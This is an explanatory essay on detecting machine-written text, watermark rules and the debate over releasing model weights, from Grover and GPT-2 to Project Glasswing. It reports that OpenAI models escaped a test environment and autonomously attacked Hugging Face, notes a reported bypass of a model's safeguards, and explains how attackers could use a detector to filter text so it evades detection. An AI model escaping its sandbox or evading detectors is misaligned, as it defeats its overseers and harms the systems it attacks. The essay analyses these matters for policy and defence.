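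A detector trained on the version it was judging typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. When trained only on the same company's earlier versions, it usually caught more than 85%, but it caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. These two versions also differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites and 6.5% of GPT-5's.

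Muse-Glimmer's weights are public, while GPT-5 is a closed model. Public weights therefore did not make a model's text easy to detect. Training on the model's output did help, and a RoBERTa detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites caught 97.4% of them. The defender did not need the generator's weights, but did need open weights to build the detector, which came from RoBERTa, a public model from 2019.

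Collecting samples from every version only partly solves the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno's 23 detectors, run together, caught nearly everything but wrongly flagged about one in eight human abstracts. A single detector trained on samples from all the versions kept false alarms below 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Rewritten abstracts keep much of the original author's content, so they are probably harder to detect than invented news articles. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-2 detector missed more than two-thirds of every version's rewrites, which suggests that a detector from 2019 would work poorly today.

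### Watermarks and the developer's own tools

A developer can make its model's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in two at each step, and the generator slightly favours tokens from one half. Readers don't notice, but a program with the key can count the favoured tokens. Human text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a watermark that raised the count to 140 would put it almost six standard deviations above the human average. The check needs the key but not the model's weights, and the developer can offer it as a hosted tool. A developer can also log its model's output and compare suspicious texts with the record. Both methods identify only text from the developer's own models, and the developer has full control over either method only while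 the model runs on its servers.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text carry a machine-readable mark and are detectable as artificial. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, a deadline introduced by the amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

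A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply, including signed metadata and watermarks. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). Tech Policy Press explains that the code combines several methods because no single one currently meets the law's requirements for effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. Metadata is particularly hard to use for text because it is attached to the file and is lost when someone copies the words. The law firm PLMJ notes that, under the code, logging is more suitable for text than fingerprinting, which identifies content by its characteristic features, but neither is sufficient on its own.

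California's rules also took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), they require generative AI services with more than one million monthly users to offer a free public detection tool and include hidden disclosures in generated content. TechInformed points out that the law's definition of a generative AI system includes text generators, but these duties cover only images, video and audio. A service that produced only written news articles, as Grover did, would not have to mark them.

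In Europe, organisations that publish machine-written text on matters of public interest must also disclose its origin to readers. The European Commission describes an exception for text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. A newspaper that meets both conditions can therefore publish a machine-written article without a visible label.

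## Whether releasing the generator holds up as a rule for disclosure

Defenders can often manage without a generator's weights, but publishing them might still do more good than harm. Zellers made the case for publishing in The Gradient, where he gave three reasons:

1. Grover and GPT-2 are not yet good enough to do much damage.
2. A serious adversary could cheaply train a similar model or a better one.
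3. Researchers need the weights to study attacks and build defences.

He concluded that developers should release such models, and that trying to lock them down might "amplify rather than prevent threats".

Zellers judged the models weak partly because news articles are long. An article of several paragraphs draws on a lot of knowledge about the world, so people and programs have many chances to detect a mistake. In his team's earlier experiments, the best classifiers of the time did poorly only on machine-written endings of one or two sentences. Propagandists also need text that stays on message, and Zellers thought getting it from Grover would take "extensive human labor".

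The largest Grover cost about $35,000 to train. Zellers expected well-funded adversaries to ignore its weights and train something much larger.

Zellers's conclusion therefore holds only for weak models. He wrote that the true danger lay in "even bigger models". A team that trained a bigger model could still argue that researchers needed its weights, but it could not argue that releasing them would do little harm. The low cost of $35,000 also weakens the case for release, because Facebook could afford it as easily as a propagandist could. The release mattered most to defenders with little money, such as university researchers.

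Zellers opposed releasing everything and wanted norms that discourage people from publishing attacks before defences exist. He disliked his own team's slow vetting and one-sided rules, and thought the next team with a larger generator might choose quite different rules. He suggested that researchers submit their work to an open reviewing site, where others could study the code of a smaller model and reviewers could vote on whether to publish the full weights. He admitted this was only a sketch. One difficulty is that reviewers would have to judge a large model by a small one, when the large model's extra ability is the reason for concern.

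### How other developers replied

In OpenAI's reply, Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release had benefits, but wrote that "releasing models enables misuse itself and defenses are not impenetrable". When they published the code for their own RoBERTa detector, they also warned that attackers could use it to evade detection.

They conceded that once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and published a smaller version, secrecy could not stop a motivated attacker from copying the rest. They had also monitored public forums and found some discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little technical skill, but no working attacks. They concluded that staged release mainly affects attackers with few or moderate resources. The low cost of replication is a weaker objection if the aim is only to hinder these attackers, since a spammer who would download a free model may have neither $35,000 nor the skill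 to train one.

Vanya Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan replicated GPT-2 as master's students at Brown University. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Like the Grover team, he believed that such models were the best tools for detecting their own text. OpenAI's later results with RoBERTa weakened that reason for release, and the samples OpenAI had published in May already gave defenders much of what they needed.

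Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2 and intended to publish his version, but Solaiman and colleagues report that he changed his mind after talking to other researchers. When a model is cheap to replicate, someone will probably publish a copy, but each developer still has to decide whether to release their own.

Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip company Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release achieved little for GPT-2 because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might be useful as a precedent. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI on similar grounds in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He expected copies within months, and admitted that the governments and corporations with most to gain could build their own. But he thought the decision gave lawmakers some time to respond,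 and let researchers practise on a fairly harmless model, where mistakes would do little harm.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that both sides had applied ideas from computer security too readily. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. The Grover team argued, as security researchers often do, that secrecy doesn't protect anyone for long. Shevlane and Dafoe instead set out the conditions under which publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. They set aside the wider benefits of open science, which could justify publication even if it weakened security somewhat.

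Shevlane and Dafoe begin with counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers or defenders would have the knowledge even without publication. A government could have built its own Grover, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers. Publication makes the most difference to people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a piece of research but could not have produced it. Published weights are particularly useful to people who cannot pay for training. Among defenders, large platforms employ many AI researchers and could probably have built such a model themselves.

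Shevlane and Dafoe's framework counts attackers' ability to discover something independently, but excludes the arguments that another researcher will soon publish it or that a paper adds only a little to what is already public. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" A researcher cannot change what an intelligence service is able to build, but can influence other researchers' decisions, which depend partly on the norms of the field. If two teams each publish because they expect the other to, both models come out, even if both teams would have preferred that neither did. The rule is easier to follow when most developers share the same norms, and Leahy's decision suggests that some did in 2019.

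The next factor is whether attackers and defenders can use what they receive. Grover's weights were close to a finished tool, and its metadata fields made articles easier to control. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging the models likely to follow from the research as well as the model at hand. Some critics had thought GPT-2 was too hard to direct to be useful for propaganda, but Grover partly solved that problem within months. Later models could weaken Zellers's point about human labour in the same way.

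Defensive knowledge can also help attackers. When the Grover team filtered out the articles its detector recognised, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could apply the same filter before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe consider this a reason not to make detectors freely available.

Shevlane and Dafoe then ask whether an effective defence exists. For a software flaw, it usually does, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely. A detector leaves the generator working as well as before, so it has to check every new article while attackers look for text it misses. Fake articles also exploit a social weakness, because readers tend to trust writing that sounds like a newspaper. Shevlane and Dafoe compare this with a fraud in which criminals imitated a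 chief executive's voice over the telephone. People have good reason to recognise each other by voice, and that habit is hard to change.

Finally, someone has to spread the defence. Software often updates itself over the internet. By contrast, when a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. A news detector falls between these cases. A platform can install it centrally but has to keep paying for the computing and dealing with false alarms. Private messages are harder to cover without surveillance. Warning the public to be more sceptical may lead people to stop believing true reports.

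Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They do not give a verdict on Grover. Its release looks defensible by their factors, but mainly because the model was too weak to help attackers much. The release did help defenders, but less than the comparison with software patches suggests.

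### Open weights as a defence in 2026

In 2019, an attacker who wanted a withheld model had to train a copy. Today anyone can download a model that writes far better than Grover, so withholding a model of Grover's quality would protect nobody.

The most advanced models are much harder to copy. Nathan Lambert guesses in his newsletter Interconnects (*Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, April 2026) that the hardware to run an eight-trillion-parameter model would cost about $10,000 a day. At that rate, running it for four days would cost more than training the largest Grover did.

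Attackers may not need to copy such a model if they can wait for a public equivalent. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Withholding a frontier model's weights therefore gives defenders time, and the value of withholding them depends on what defenders can do in those months.

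An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best recent evidence that defenders need open weights. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial hosted models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. They could run the model on their own machines, so no stolen credentials had to leave the company.

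Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, and that open source is "the fastest way to put them in everyone's hands". The company was more careful in its post, writing that the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

OpenAI then announced that two of its models had carried out the attack after escaping a test environment. According to Sherman (2026), they were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Keeping the stronger model private had not prevented the attack. But Hugging Face had done its analysis with another developer's model, so the case supports making the weights of some capable models public, but not the claim that defenders need the same model the attacker used.

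Defenders of openness also still cite the history of computer security. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe points to earlier disputes over encryption and tools such as Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks that security teams use to test their own systems. He writes that people feared each technology would help attackers, but the argument that it benefits defenders prevailed every time. This analogy fits AI that finds software flaws better than it fits Grover, because programmers can patch the flaws it finds.

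The case against open weights is that a developer cannot withdraw a published model or keep its safeguards in place. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by British and American government institutes of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. TechInformed reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks, and that Moonshot has since published the weights. Kimi K3 still trailed the leading models by a wide margin. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing. The strongest comparison models, tested without their usual safeguards, succeeded on an average of 20.

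Such gaps matter to the marginal-risk argument, under which only the harm a release adds to what attackers can already do counts. Anthropic used this argument in June 2026, when the US government restricted Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5 because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* quotes Anthropic's reply that the capability was "already available in other publicly-available models".

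If that is true, restricting one model achieves little. But as a rule for the whole field, the argument has the weakness that Shevlane and Dafoe identified. Each release raises the baseline developers use to judge the next one, so small steps can add up to a large increase in risk. Once Kimi K3's weights are public, though, defenders have to plan for attackers who have them, whether or not Moonshot should have released them.

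The question remains unsettled, even for Lambert. In April he wrote that earlier alarms over GPT-2 and GPT-4 had passed, but said cyberattacks might be a "red line" for open models. By the end of October, after a wave of critical software flaws had been disclosed, he was asking whether he had been mistaken. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he described emergency security teams as strained but thought this could be a sign of "the system working".

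### Giving defenders Claude Mythos Preview first

Anthropic tried a different approach with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would give selected defenders access to the model and had no plans to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They used the model through hosted services, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. The flaws the model had already found included one that had survived 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

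*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, directly compares the case with GPT-2. It says Anthropic's approach comes from "OpenAI's early playbook" and that the caution may be justified but has elements of a publicity stunt. The evidence of danger was much stronger for Mythos, because other people could check the flaws it reported. OpenAI had worried about misuse of GPT-2 but could not find any.

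By 22 May, Anthropic and outside security firms had checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious in open-source software. About 91% were real and 62% were confirmed as serious, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

Repairs were much slower elsewhere. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic expected more patches to follow. But some maintainers, often volunteers, asked it to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. The model had made flaws easy to find, and progress was now limited by the work of fixing them and distributing the fixes, as in the last part of Shevlane and Dafoe's framework.

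The delay mattered because Anthropic did not expect its lead to last. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project.

A week later, Anthropic opened Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the public (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). Within days, the US government imposed restrictions on both Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, so the timing of a release no longer depended on the developer alone. Fortune reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 after two weeks of work with the government.

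Project Glasswing keeps the Grover team's idea that a model capable of an attack is also valuable for defence, and that defenders should have it early. But it doesn't release the model publicly or share its weights. It also doesn't assume that the model is too weak to do much harm. Anthropic restricted Mythos because it considered the model dangerous.

Zellers and Anthropic both expected others to build similar models soon. Zellers therefore saw little point in withholding Grover, while Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. A head start helps more with software flaws than with fake news, because a patch still protects a program after attackers have caught up. Months of private access to Grover might have produced a better detector, but the next generator could have evaded it.

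Restricting access also has drawbacks. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper as observing that a private company now held powerful, previously unknown attacks on almost every well-known software project. Platformer adds that this gave others more reason to steal the model's weights. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the restrictions excessive and likely to harm security in the long run. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, however, Willison (2026) thought the extra time for trusted teams was worth the trade-off.

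The vetting problems that Zellers described in 2019 also returned on a larger scale. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access that security professionals can apply for, covering its current and future models. Solaiman and colleagues had similarly proposed in 2019 that researchers be vetted once and then given access to several models on the same terms. Vetting applicants once could reduce the work of checking them, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

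Organisations outside the richest countries have the most to lose from such a system. Yadav writes in *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* that Anthropic does not publish its list of Glasswing members and that most of the developing world has no way to join. A hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to defend itself with publicly available tools, so he recommends that most countries build their cyber defences on open models.
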